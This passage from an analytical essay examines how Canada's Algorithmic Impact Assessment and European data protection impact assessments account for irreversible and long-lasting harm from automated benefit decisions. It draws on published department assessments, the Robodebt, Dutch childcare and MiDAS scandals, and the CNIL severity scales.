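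The questions about the size of the impact are similarly narrow. Four are about "individuals", with one each on rights and freedoms, equality and dignity, health, and economic interests. A fifth covers damage to an ecosystem. The Secretariat's web page also names communities, but none of these questions is about them.

### When the department doesn't know

Departments often have to complete the form before they know what the system will do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. The same instruction was on the earlier page.

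A few questions let a department record that it doesn't know the answer. It can choose "Unknown" for the proportion of clients covered, and "Unsure" on whether the training data represent them fairly. The questions on reversibility and duration have no such option. If nobody knows whether the harm would be permanent, the rule leads the department to record it as "Reversible" and "most likely to be brief". An official can explain the uncertainty in the text box that follows these questions, but the score will be the same as for a system the department has tested thoroughly and found harmless.

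Under the AIA's rule, ignorance lowers the score and so can reduce the safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of what follows from Arrow and Fisher's case for keeping choices open. The effect is likely to be strongest for new kinds of software, because departments have the least experience of how those go wrong.

The same rule is cautious for the mitigation questions. A department that doesn't know whether its software keeps a proper audit trail gets the lowest mitigation score for that question, which makes it less likely to qualify for the 15% deduction. Officials may have wanted one simple instruction for the whole form, though the Secretariat doesn't give a reason. The department can also replace a guess with evidence in the second AIA, before launch, if it has collected some since the first.

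The newer wording of the questions also encourages more cautious answers. In version 0.10.0, departments stated how long impacts "will" last and what the impacts on rights, health and so on "will likely be". In the 2025 text, they state how long impacts "could" last and what they "may be". If benefit software ruins one claimant in a thousand, an official could fairly have answered under the old wording that there would likely be little impact on anyone's economic interests. Under the new wording, the official could answer that the impact may be very high.

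The form sets no threshold for how unlikely a harm must be before an official can ignore it. "May" could cover a harm that happens every week or one that has never happened anywhere, so departments could give very different answers about similar systems, depending on how unlikely a harm they are willing to consider. The reversibility question kept its old wording, and its middle answer, "Likely reversible", mixes the chance of undoing a harm with the difficulty of doing so.

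The revision also dropped version 0.10.0's question about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. The 2025 text has no equivalent, but some of the new questions partly make up for this. One covers the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, with four possible answers up to "Very high impact". Another asks whether malicious actors are especially likely to exploit the system, for example for financial gain.

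### How officials have described Level IV

An undated early draft, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, reserved the most severe level, Level IV, for cases where an error could cause "serious to catastrophic harm". It covered impacts on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment, but did not yet mention reversibility or duration.

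By 2023, the directive's Appendix B, which describes the four levels, had replaced this language. The most severe decisions were now those with very high impacts that would "often" be "irreversible and perpetual". The levels below matched the answers on the form:

| Impact level | Typical impacts in the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
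| IV | Irreversible and perpetual |

The two questions on reversibility and duration supplied only about 6% of the available points on the form described on the earlier web page, if each was worth 4 points. Yet the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote on that same page that these criteria distinguished the levels, and anyone reading this table would reasonably assume that they decided the level.

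The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat began a fourth review of the directive in 2024 and proposed new level descriptions that November in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Each description covers the context in which the system operates, the riskiness of its data and the impacts of the decision. At Level IV, the context and data carry very high risk, and the decision will likely have "very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts" on at least some of the listed interests. These are the interests of individuals, communities and other entities, and the health of an ecosystem. The list does not include society as a whole, which was in the early draft.

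According to the review, the change was meant to describe the levels in a way that "more accurately" reflected the areas the AIA assesses. The Secretariat was adjusting the description to fit the scoring. It could instead have given permanence enough points to justify the old description, but the proposal for Appendix B doesn't discuss that option.

It isn't clear which wording is now in force. The Secretariat planned to publish the revised directive in late spring 2025, and its May 2026 web page cites a version that differs from both the 2023 text and the proposal. For example, the requirement for a gender-based analysis is section 6.3.8 in the cited version, but was 6.3.6 in 2023 and 6.3.7 in the proposal.

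The 2026 page follows the proposal's general approach. It no longer describes the levels as differing by reversibility and duration. It lists both as factors alongside the system's context and the risk from its data, which describes the score more accurately. "Perpetual" is still the top answer on duration in the 2025 questionnaire.

### What a higher level requires

Appendix C lists the safeguards for each level. The main differences in the November 2024 proposal are these:

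| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human decides | Human decides |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text required Treasury Board approval at Level IV and a human final decision at Levels III and IV, but no approval at the two lower levels. A deputy head is the senior official who runs a department, while the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so a department that wants a Level IV system cannot approve it itself. According to the 2026 web page, expert review and human involvement still increase with the impact level. The page gives no details about approval, so the Treasury Board's role is certain only for the 2023 text, but a later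 change is unlikely because the Secretariat proposed keeping that role.

The most important step for a benefit claimant is probably the one from Level II to Level III. At Level II and below, software can refuse a claim without an official looking at the case first, although the proposal would have humans monitor quality and be able to override decisions. From Level III, a human must make the final decision, and so has a chance to catch a mistake before the claimant loses any income. This check matters most when nobody can repair the damage afterwards. But an answer of "Irreversible" doesn't trigger the requirement by itself, because neither version of Appendix C has a rule based on that answer. A human has to decide only when the score reaches about half of all the points on the form.

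Level IV adds less to Level III than the official descriptions suggest. Under the 2023 text, it added a second expert, a check that staff had completed their training, and the Treasury Board's approval. The proposal gives both levels the same training, leaving only the extra expert and the higher approval as differences. The 15% deduction can remove both requirements for a system with a raw score of up to 150, even if its department answered "Irreversible" and "perpetual".

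No impact level prohibits a system, but the fourth review proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses that would be barred outright. Its examples include scoring people on their social behaviour and taking police action based only on an AI prediction of crime. None of these examples depends on how long the harm lasts or whether anyone can undo it. According to the accompanying text, officials should also consider the cumulative effects of AI on communities and "risks to the democracy of Canada", which are broader harms than any AIA question covers.

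In its consultation response, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the AI safety group AIGS Canada called for a different approach to severe risks, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. It wanted departments to plan for adverse scenarios and to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A department making a safety case for benefit software would have to explain how it would prevent or contain a permanent harm, whereas on the AIA it can choose "Irreversible", which adds points to its score, and continue without giving that explanation.

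## Do departments' answers fit what happens when benefits are wrongly denied?

Some departments have used the AIA's text box on reversibility and duration to argue that an impact is reversible because someone can correct the decision later.

### The published answers

Employment and Social Development Canada has published two assessments of its software for employment insurance claims that are waiting for recalculation. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, and the benefit may go up, go down or stay the same. About 300,000 of these cases arise each year. The software predicts the result for old claims, so the department can close those it expects to stay the same and give the rest to officers.

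Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada assessed two tools for work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools find routine applicants eligible and sort the other applications by complexity. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an assistant that summarises files and recommends next steps to staff who clear overdue pay cases for federal employees.

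| System | Reversibility | Duration | Reason given | Raw score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, first assessment | Reversible | Brief | One decision about claims that are no longer active | 27 | II |
| Insurance claims, later assessment | Reversible | Brief | The software will reduce the backlog | 30 | I |
| Work permits | Reversible | Months, with some effects lasting longer | Refused applicants can reapply or go to court, and the tools can't refuse anyone | 52 | II |
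| Federal pay cases | Likely reversible | Brief | Staff can amend a wrong transaction | 54, cut to 46 for mitigation | II |

In all four assessments, the answers to both questions fall below the two most severe options. The levels are also low in a slightly larger group. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, lists seven published assessments, including the one for work permits, all at Level II. With the three from other departments added, nine of the ten are Level II and one is Level I.

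Ten assessments are too few to show that no department has ever answered "Irreversible" or reported Level IV. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 published assessments, nearly half from the immigration department. Later assessments on the Open Government Portal include one for facial recognition in the passport programme, released in August 2025, and one for study permit extensions, released in November 2025.

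The two insurance assessments give the same answers but don't support them equally well. In the first, Employment and Social Development Canada reasoned that closing an old claim was a single decision with no effect on current or future claims. Its worst case was that the software would class a claim as "No Change" when the claimant was entitled to a higher rate. The department estimated a median loss of $300 and an average loss of $900, so some people would lose well over $900, but the loss would be small for most claimants.

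In the later assessment, the department kept the worst case but left out the sums. It explained its answers of "Reversible" and "brief" with a paragraph about reducing the backlog, and pasted the same paragraph into its answers to five other questions, including the one on people's rights.

The department can still pay a claimant what it owes, so in that sense the error is reversible. But somebody has to notice the error first, and a person whose claim closes may have no reason to suspect one. The department relies on random checks by staff and on claimants who ask about their files. When the software was rated Level II, the directive required a public notice and an expert review. The later assessment scored three points higher but rated the software Level I, presumably because the newer form had more points available, so the directive no longer required either safeguard.

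Both assessments put the software's accuracy on unchanged claims at 90%. If this means that 90% of the claims it closes needed no change, the software does no better than closing every claim unread, because the department expected only about 10% of claims to change.

The work permit assessment contains the clearest version of the argument that a decision's impact is reversible because the decision can be appealed. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada wrote that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. It added that it approves many people it has refused before, and that the impact of "most refusals" is not perpetual. This may be true of the decision, but if an employer fills the job in the meantime, a new permit won't bring it back. Even a successful judicial review normally sends the application to another officer for a fresh decision.

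The department also answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but that the impact on rights, dignity, health and economic interests would be little or none. It can defend both answers only because the first is about getting or losing a permit and the second is about the effects of the sorting tools.

More severe answers wouldn't have changed the work permit system's level. If each question is worth up to 4 points, answers of "Irreversible" and "perpetual" would have brought its score to 57 out of 126, or 45%, which is still Level II.

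The pay assistant handles cases that are more than 365 days old, in a backlog linked to problems with the government's Phoenix pay system. Public Services and Procurement Canada expected the impacts to be brief because staff can amend an incorrect transaction. But it also wrote that its manual processes weren't keeping pace with new cases, so another mistake could join the backlog and take a long time to fix. It rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate", which added 2 points to its risk score, even though the department was describing a benefit to pay staff, whose work would become less tedious.

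### What happened when people could appeal

An appeal makes an impact reversible only if the person learns of the decision in time, challenges it, wins, and can then recover what they lost because of it. People had a right of appeal in three well-known benefit scandals outside Canada, but it failed at a different point in each.

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income from tax records over the year and demanded repayment if the average looked too high for the benefits they had received. Someone who worked for six months and lawfully claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe money. In the Netherlands, the tax authority reclaimed childcare benefits from parents it suspected of fraud, and a small mistake in the paperwork could cost a family the whole year's benefit. Michigan's MiDAS system compared unemployment claims with employers' records and, when they didn't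 match, could find the claimant guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official finding | A royal commission (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" | A parliamentary inquiry (2020) found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law | The state agency's own review found about 85% of the fully automated fraud findings wrong |
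| People affected | About 433,000 | Roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 40,000 |
| Period before correction | 2015 to late 2019 | Mid-2000s to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Repayment | Refunds from 2020 | Compensation from 2020, with cases still open in 2025 | Refunds by 2017 |
| Losses that repayment didn't undo | Suicides, years of fear and distress | Lost homes and jobs, broken families | Bankruptcies, damaged credit |

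In Michigan, many people did not know they had anything to appeal. The agency sent questions about suspected fraud to online accounts that claimants had often stopped using once their benefits ended, and the system treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. People had 30 days to file an ordinary appeal. Some first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum.

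Dutch parents appealed, and for years they lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the tax authority's view that the law allowed it to reclaim the whole benefit over a partial error. The court changed its position only in October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry criticised the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. Even if an official had answered the AIA's question in 2015, while parents were still losing, they could truthfully have written that every parent had access to an independent court.

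Australians who appealed individually had more success. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't by itself prove a debt. The government didn't challenge such rulings in court, where a loss would have set a precedent. It also didn't apply them to everyone else, so each successful appeal reversed only one decision. The scheme ran for more than two further years, until the government conceded in a Federal Court case that one woman's debt was unlawful.

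According to the Federal Court judgment that approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. It eventually refunded the money, paid A$112 million under that settlement, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. But the royal commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

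The Dutch government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. More than a thousand children of affected parents had gone into care, but the scandal may explain few of these placements, which many people took as the clearest example of harm that money couldn't repair. Statistics Netherlands later compared affected families with similar ones and found that, in general, the scandal hadn't made child protection measures more likely. Other losses are less disputed, such as jobs that parents gave up because they could no longer afford childcare.

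The AIA answers "Difficult to reverse" and "Impacts can last years" would describe all three cases better than "Reversible" and "brief". The top duration answer, "Most impacts are perpetual", would be wrong if read literally, because some of the people affected died but most recovered.

These are some of the worst failures on record, so they don't show how often appeals fail. A typical loss of $300 on a closed insurance claim is also much less serious than a demand for thousands of dollars from someone living on benefits. But the scandals do undermine the inference that a decision is reversible because people can appeal it, since a right of appeal existed in all of them. To justify answering "Reversible", a department would need to know how many people with wrong decisions appeal, how long they wait for a result, and what happens to them while they wait.

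In an evaluation of its disability benefits, Veterans Affairs Canada (2022) explained that veterans can ask the department for a review or go to an independent tribunal. It also acknowledged that a long wait for a first decision or a review can significantly affect veterans' access to benefits and services that could improve their well-being. The Veterans Ombud's *The Veterans Affairs Canada Internal Review Process* examined a separate appeal route, for health care benefits. The Ombud criticised refusal letters that didn't appear to acknowledge the veteran's arguments or evidence. Veterans will find it hard to argue their next claim if they can't tell why the first one failed.

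### The departments' side

Departments can reply that none of the Canadian tools does what MiDAS did. The tools in their assessments mostly sort cases, approve the easy ones or help staff find information, and officials make the refusals.

The argument matters most for refugees, because a wrong refusal could leave someone in danger. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Automation to help process privately sponsored refugee applications* gives the tool's impact level as moderate and states that an officer makes every decision on the refugee part of an application. Veterans Affairs Canada describes its Claim Summary Tool for disability benefits similarly. The Government of Canada published that tool's assessment in February 2026. The tool organises long medical and service records and highlights key details, and employees review the information and make the final decision on every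 claim.

The departments have a point about what the score should cover. If officials had to score every tool by the worst harm its programme could cause, a spellchecker for refusal letters would get the same answers on reversibility as a tool that decided whom to refuse. Sorting tools may also prevent some of the harm that comes from waiting, since the immigration department adopted its work permit tools after processing times exceeded its own standards.

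Sorting applications can matter a great deal to the applicants. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials would check by hand. Officials demanded repayment under a harsh rule that the model hadn't created, so someone filling in an impact form for the model alone could have recorded little direct harm. A summary can similarly affect a disability claim if it leaves out the one medical report that would have changed the mind of the employee deciding it.

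Human involvement reduced the errors in Michigan but did not eliminate them. Besides the fully automated findings, the agency reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings that involved a person to some degree, and judged 44% of those wrong.

The visitor visa tool has a safeguard against this sort of influence, because the officers who decide on applications don't see its rules or analysis. But *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tool's assessment doesn't adequately capture another harm, which is waiting. The paper compares the assessment with Reddit posts by visa applicants. The immigration department had placed the tool at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as little or none. Applicants described what a refusal or delay would make them miss. One was pregnant and due in November, and wanted her parents with her, but the department had already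 refused them once.

People who post about their visas aren't a representative sample, and we can't tell from their posts whether the tool made anyone wait longer. Still, the pregnant applicant's case shows that being able to reapply doesn't always make a refusal reversible, because if her parents get a visa in January, they will have missed the birth.

Departments don't have to complete an AIA for a benefit programme as a whole, and some sorting tools are also exempt. *Uses of technology across the department*, from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, describes one such tool, which assigns applications from returning Mexican farm workers to officers. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough to do on paper. Most of the damage came from the practices around it, including requiring people to disprove debts with payslips several years old and using private debt collectors. An official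 who assessed only the averaging software might have missed these practices.

### Self-scoring and the choice of what to measure

Every answer in the table came from a department that wanted to use the tool. Deshaies, the Treasury Board official, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved but remained uneven. Departments don't have to consult the Treasury Board's team. In the early years they often left the form to their IT staff. Deshaies suggested that these staff may know too little about law or social effects to complete it well.

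Publication allows some outside scrutiny. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the AIA, was pleasantly surprised when the immigration department released an analysis by gender and age alongside one of its assessments. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the department sorted applicants. However, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register, concludes that the register obscures both the discretion officials exercise and the uncertainty in the systems.

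Expert review is a stronger check in principle, but a department's own answers help determine whether the directive requires one. The insurance software needed no expert review at Level I, so no outsider had to ask why the department explained its answer of "Reversible" with a paragraph about backlogs. When a review happens, it may focus on the technology. Das and colleagues found that the National Research Council's review of the visitor visa tool mainly evaluated how the department had built the model. The reviewers liked the simple decision tree, which is easy to explain, and suggested trying more complex methods.

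Forms like this can still make people think harder about risk. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students play roles such as product manager and fill in one of three existing questionnaires, including Canada's, for an imaginary AI system. They found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how the students saw the risks, although the students had doubts about whether it could be used to foresee or prevent harm. But an official who reports a high risk may delay a project or have to ask a minister to approve it, and the students faced no such consequences.

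Besides bias, a gap between the impacts departments measure and the harms people experience could explain mild answers. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, found that assessors in several fields measure impacts as stand-ins for harms. They warn that organisations may settle on impacts that make sense internally but are too far from what people experience.

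The existence of an appeal is a proxy for whether people recover from a wrong decision. An official can confirm that an appeal exists in a few minutes by reading the department's rules. To find out whether people recovered, the official would have to contact some of them, perhaps years later. Metcalf and colleagues recommend keeping impacts as close as possible to the harms, and involving affected communities as well as technical experts. Employment and Social Development Canada consulted lawyers, privacy staff and others inside government about its insurance software, but in both assessments it answered "No" when asked whether it had consulted anyone outside government.

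Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a different approach, a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. They also ask who pays for this work and how an organisation responds once it has the evidence.

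## How do data protection impact assessments weigh lasting harm?

In the European Union, an office that wanted software to help decide disability claims would first have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places this legal duty on the controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data. A DPIA has no equivalent of the AIA's 169 points. The controller judges how severe and how likely each harm is, so the weight given to lasting harm depends largely on whether "severe" covers it.

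### When the law requires a DPIA

Article 35 applies when processing is likely to result in a high risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies. It names three cases in which a controller always needs a DPIA:

- automated evaluation of people that is systematic and extensive, and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records
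- systematic monitoring of public places on a large scale.

Disability benefit software could easily meet the first two. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, lists nine further warning signs in its *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). They include data about vulnerable people and processing that stops someone from using a service. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (2018), the ICO tells organisations to do a DPIA whenever they use profiling or sensitive data to help decide on access to a benefit. Under the GDPR, an organisation that skips a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

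A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people affected.

The GDPR's recitals are introductory passages that help courts and regulators interpret the law. Recital 75 describes risks "of varying likelihood and severity" that could lead to physical, material or non-material damage, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and any other significant economic or social disadvantage. Under Recital 76, controllers should judge likelihood and severity objectively, from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Neither recital explains what makes one harm more severe than another, and the law firm BTO (2018) complained that the GDPR doesn't explicitly define "risk"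 either.

Article 35 and the two recitals don't mention whether a harm can be undone or how long it lasts. Recital 75 refers to "unauthorised reversal of pseudonymisation", but that means working out whose data it is after someone has removed the names. Regulators' guidance mentions duration, but usually means how long an organisation processes or stores the data. That is a poor guide to how long the harm lasts, because a hospital can keep a file for forty years without hurting anyone and a leak that takes a minute can affect someone for life.

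### The French severity scale

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, publishes a scale that refers to irreversible harm. The scale covers direct and indirect impacts, and the CNIL warns that its examples may be very different in other contexts.

| Level | What happens to people | Some of the CNIL's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Nothing, or a few inconveniences that they overcome without any problem | Spam, a passing headache, time spent repeating paperwork |
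| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences that they can overcome despite a few difficulties | A fine imposed by mistake, denial of an administrative service, a minor illness |
| 3. Significant | Significant consequences that they should be able to overcome, but with real and serious difficulties | Loss of a job or home, depression, long-term damage to health |
| 4. Maximum | "Significant, or even irreversible, consequences, which they may not overcome" | Death, permanent injury, inability to work, substantial debts, loss of family ties |

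All four levels depend on how well people can recover. Reversibility therefore shapes the whole scale, but on the AIA it is only one question, probably worth 4 points. The CNIL's wording is also about the person's recovery, so it isn't enough that an official can correct the decision. A refused benefit might start at level 2, as the denial of an administrative service. The harm reaches level 3 if the claimant then loses their home, and level 4 if they can't find another. The English edition calls the level 4 example "inability to relocate", but in the French original, CNIL's *PIA, les bases de connaissances* (2018), it clearly means being unable to find new housing.

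A harm doesn't have to be irreversible to reach level 4. People sometimes pay off substantial debts, and the phrase "or even" makes irreversibility an extreme case within the level. The French text uses *irrémédiables*, which is closer to "irremediable" than "irreversible". The difference could matter for someone who loses the use of a hand but receives generous support for life. The injury is irreversible, but one might think the support remedies it.

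Duration appears only in the scale's examples, and not very consistently. Physical illness with long-term harm is at level 3, but "long-term or permanent" physical ailments are at level 4. Level 2 even gives disability as an example of a "minor but real harm". An assessor would get little help from the scale in distinguishing a ten-year illness from a lifelong one.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, separates reversible and irreversible harm more clearly than the CNIL does. Its scale for harm to people puts "serious but reversible" damage one level below irreversible damage. The CNIL's scale, however, can give the top rating to a loss that someone could reverse in theory but never will in practice.

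Earlier, the CNIL's *Methodology for Privacy Risk Management* (2012) had assessors rate two things from 1 to 4, how easily someone could identify the people in the data and how serious the harm would be, and add the two numbers. A total below 5 meant negligible severity, 5 meant limited, 6 significant and 7 or 8 maximum. If a leak could get people killed (4) but identifying them from the data seemed virtually impossible (1), the total was 5, the same as for a leak of names and addresses (4) that would cause only minor annoyance (1). Both counted as limited, and the assessor could then skip the study of how the leak might happen.

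The later editions base severity mainly on the harm itself. Assessors may still raise or lower it based on how identifiable people are, who might misuse the data, and how many recipients or connected systems there are. The 2012 edition also let them raise severity by one level if very many people were affected. The 2018 list of factors omits the number of people, but the French version introduces the list with "such as", so an assessor could probably still consider it.

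### A leak of health records

Suppose a benefits office stores the names and full medical reports of 200,000 people who have claimed disability benefits. Under the CNIL's method, the office would consider three "feared events": someone gets access to the data without permission, as in a leak; the data change when they shouldn't; or the data disappear.

For most of the 200,000, a leak might mean some weeks of worry. A few hundred could lose a job or face blackmail over a psychiatric diagnosis, which is level 3. One or two might kill themselves, which is level 4. The CNIL tells assessors to choose the level that best matches the potential impacts, but doesn't specify whether that means the typical impact or the worst one. Level 4 seems the better answer, because the scale describes what people "may" encounter and the 2012 edition had assessors record the most serious potential impacts. Rare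 but permanent harm can therefore reach the top of this scale, but it may not reach the top answer to the AIA's duration question, which is about "most impacts".

Likelihood also has four levels, which the CNIL illustrates with the theft of paper documents. Theft is "extremely easy" (4) from a public lobby, possible (3) from offices behind a reception desk, and difficult (2) from a room with a badge reader. It doesn't seem possible (1) if the room also requires an access code.

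The office rates the likelihood of each way its records could leak. It rates the theft of an employee's laptop 2, because staff seldom take laptops home, and an attacker tricking an employee into revealing a password 3. CNIL's *PIA, methodology* (2015) assigns the risk the highest of these ratings, so its likelihood is 3.

This rule ignores how many threats there are. If ten unrelated threats each had a 5% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%, but the office would rate the risk the same as if there were only one such threat.

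On the CNIL's four-by-four grid, the leak starts at severity 4 and likelihood 3. Safeguards can then move it in either direction:

| Safeguards | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords only | 4 | 3 |
| Staff also need a physical security key, and laptops are encrypted | 4 | 2 |
| Staff can also open only their own cases and can't download files in bulk | 4 | 1 |
| The office also deletes each medical report after the decision, keeping only a short finding on eligibility | 3 | 1 |

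These ratings are invented, but the pattern follows from the method. Security measures make a leak less likely but barely change its consequences. The severity falls only when the office holds less of the sensitive data, so the CNIL describes collecting less data as a way to reduce severity. The AIA applies one mitigation deduction to the whole score, whereas the grid still shows the potential harm at level 4 after the office has added all its security measures.

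The office also cannot undo a leak once someone has seen the data, such as an employer who learns of a diagnosis. By contrast, it can restore lost benefit applications, one of the CNIL's examples, from a backup, and staff can correct a record that someone has altered.

Deleting the reports can also harm claimants, because a claimant who appeals may need the medical report that the office relied on. The CNIL lists loss of evidence for a court case at level 4, which makes this risk as severe as the one that deletion is meant to reduce. To avoid it, the office could give each claimant a copy before deleting its own, or wait until the time for appeals has passed.

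### Can a controller accept a very severe but unlikely harm?

Suppose the office needs to keep the full reports, which leaves the risk at severity 4 and likelihood 1. Under the 2012 French method, a controller could accept a risk of high severity and low likelihood only if it showed that it couldn't reduce the severity and that the likelihood was negligible. The office could therefore go ahead if it did need the full reports. If the likelihood had been 2, it would have had to do more.

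The rule had an exception for processing whose benefits greatly outweighed the risks. The CNIL's own example seems to be allowed only under this exception, because one risk still has significant severity and limited likelihood after all the safeguards, which the basic rule wouldn't allow.

The newer French materials set no such threshold. In CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018), assessors decide for themselves whether the safeguards reduce each risk enough, then record the severity and likelihood that remain.

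European and British guidance could lead to different conclusions in this case. According to a footnote in the EDPB's template, a controller may have to treat a risk as unacceptable when its severity is very high, however unlikely the event is. Under the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?*, harm has to be "more than remote" to count as a high risk, although a significant possibility of very serious harm may be enough. So the office could reasonably reject the risk in Paris but, if it thought a leak was only a remote possibility, rate the same risk as less than high in London. The ICO is reviewing its guidance after UK law changed in June 2025.

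The rating matters because Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts if a high risk remains that the controller can't reduce. Under the CNIL's *PIA An overview of the requirements and methodology* (2024), processing can go ahead if the residual risks are low, but consultation is mandatory if they are high and no further measure can address them. In its 2018 guidance, the ICO promised an answer within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases. The ICO could advise against the processing, issue a formal warning or ban the processing.

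Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued jointly in 2017, and the EDPB later endorsed, come closest to treating irreversibility as a threshold. One of their examples of a remaining risk that a controller cannot accept without consulting the regulator is that people may suffer significant or even irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, which is almost exactly the CNIL's top level. Another is a risk that seems obviously bound to happen. The guidelines join the two examples with "and/or", so on a literal reading, a possible irreversible harm is enough by itself to require consultation, even if it is unlikely.

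I̶n̶ practice this gate is easy to avoid.

The controller rates the harm, so an office that calls it "significant" instead of "maximum", or judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, can start without consulting anyone. The ICO expected to see only a small percentage of DPIAs. The rating also leaves much room for disagreement. The guidelines give a layoff as an example of a consequence that people may not overcome, while the CNIL places job loss at level 3.

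Benefit systems may face a stricter requirement that doesn't depend on whether harm is permanent. Under Article 36(5) of the GDPR, a country can require controllers to consult the regulator, or get its authorisation, for work in the public interest such as social protection and public health. Where such a law exists, a benefits office must comply even if it rates every risk as negligible.

### Towards a single European method

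The EDPB adopted its DPIA template in March 2026 and announced it the following month in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) as a way to make DPIAs more consistent across Europe. Controllers describe their own severity scales, which the template says often have two to five levels. They then record the likelihood and severity of each risk, any "modulating factors", the resulting risk level and whether that level is acceptable. The template has no entry for the reversibility or duration of a harm. Controllers could mention either under modulating factors, but the form doesn't prompt them to.

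For wrongly refused benefits, it may matter more that the EDPB's template puts threats from the processing as designed in the same risk table as those from accidents and attacks. The risk table in the CNIL's 2018 templates covers only unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes and disappearance. Suppose the office's software reads accurate records but refuses a valid claim because its designers chose a bad rule. No data have leaked, changed or vanished, so the error doesn't fit any row of the CNIL's table. The CNIL would expect the office to deal with the error under legal principles such as data quality and people's rights, which it calls "non-negotiable" whatever the level of risk, but the office wouldn't give the refusal a severity level. With the EDPB's template, the office would have to rate how badly a wrong refusal could hurt someone.

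The template also ends with a decision, and one option is that the controller must abandon the processing. The AIA has no such outcome at any impact level.

The EDPB took comments on the draft template until 9 June 2026. It planned for every national authority to then adopt the final version, either as its only template or as a standard with which national templates must be compatible. The law firm Matheson advised clients in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that using the template was voluntary for the time being but might become mandatory.

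That could happen through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Each national authority now publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA and may publish another of processing that doesn't. The proposal would replace these with two lists for the whole EU. The EDPB would draft them, along with a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them. The existing Article 35 applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree to the changes.

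A common method could settle whether severity ratings must account for permanence. A scale like the CNIL's would require controllers throughout the EU to consider whether people can recover, but if the method left the scale open, as the template does, an organisation could continue to rate severity without considering recovery.

### Whose harm counts?

A DPIA can cover more than privacy. The ICO tells organisations to consider any of people's rights and freedoms, which include life, liberty and protection from discrimination. It describes the focus as the potential for harm "to individuals or to society at large". (The EU's AI Act has a separate fundamental rights impact assessment.) The number of people affected also matters. Recital 75 mentions processing that affects many people, and large scale is one of the signs that a controller needs a DPIA.

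On this broad reading, a DPIA could cover a catastrophe. Suppose a government keeps a register of the religion and address of ten million people. A later regime, or an invading army, could use it to find and kill members of a minority. Those deaths would result from the use of personal data, and an assessor could rate them at the CNIL's level 4. But level 4 is the highest rating on the scale, and it also applies to a single suicide after a leak of health records.

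The narrower reading starts from the requirement that the risk come from processing personal data. Software that opens a dam's gates according to water levels may use no personal data, and then it needs no DPIA, even if a fault could flood a town.

AI models are a harder case, because developers often train them on text that contains personal data. CNIL's *Carrying out a data protection impact assessment when necessary* explains that a DPIA for developing an AI system assesses the risks for individuals whose data the developer could collect. If such a model later helps someone make a biological weapon that kills people, one could argue that the deaths result from the training, which involved personal data. Article 35 also refers to "natural persons" in general, not only to the people in the data.

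I find a simple test more convincing

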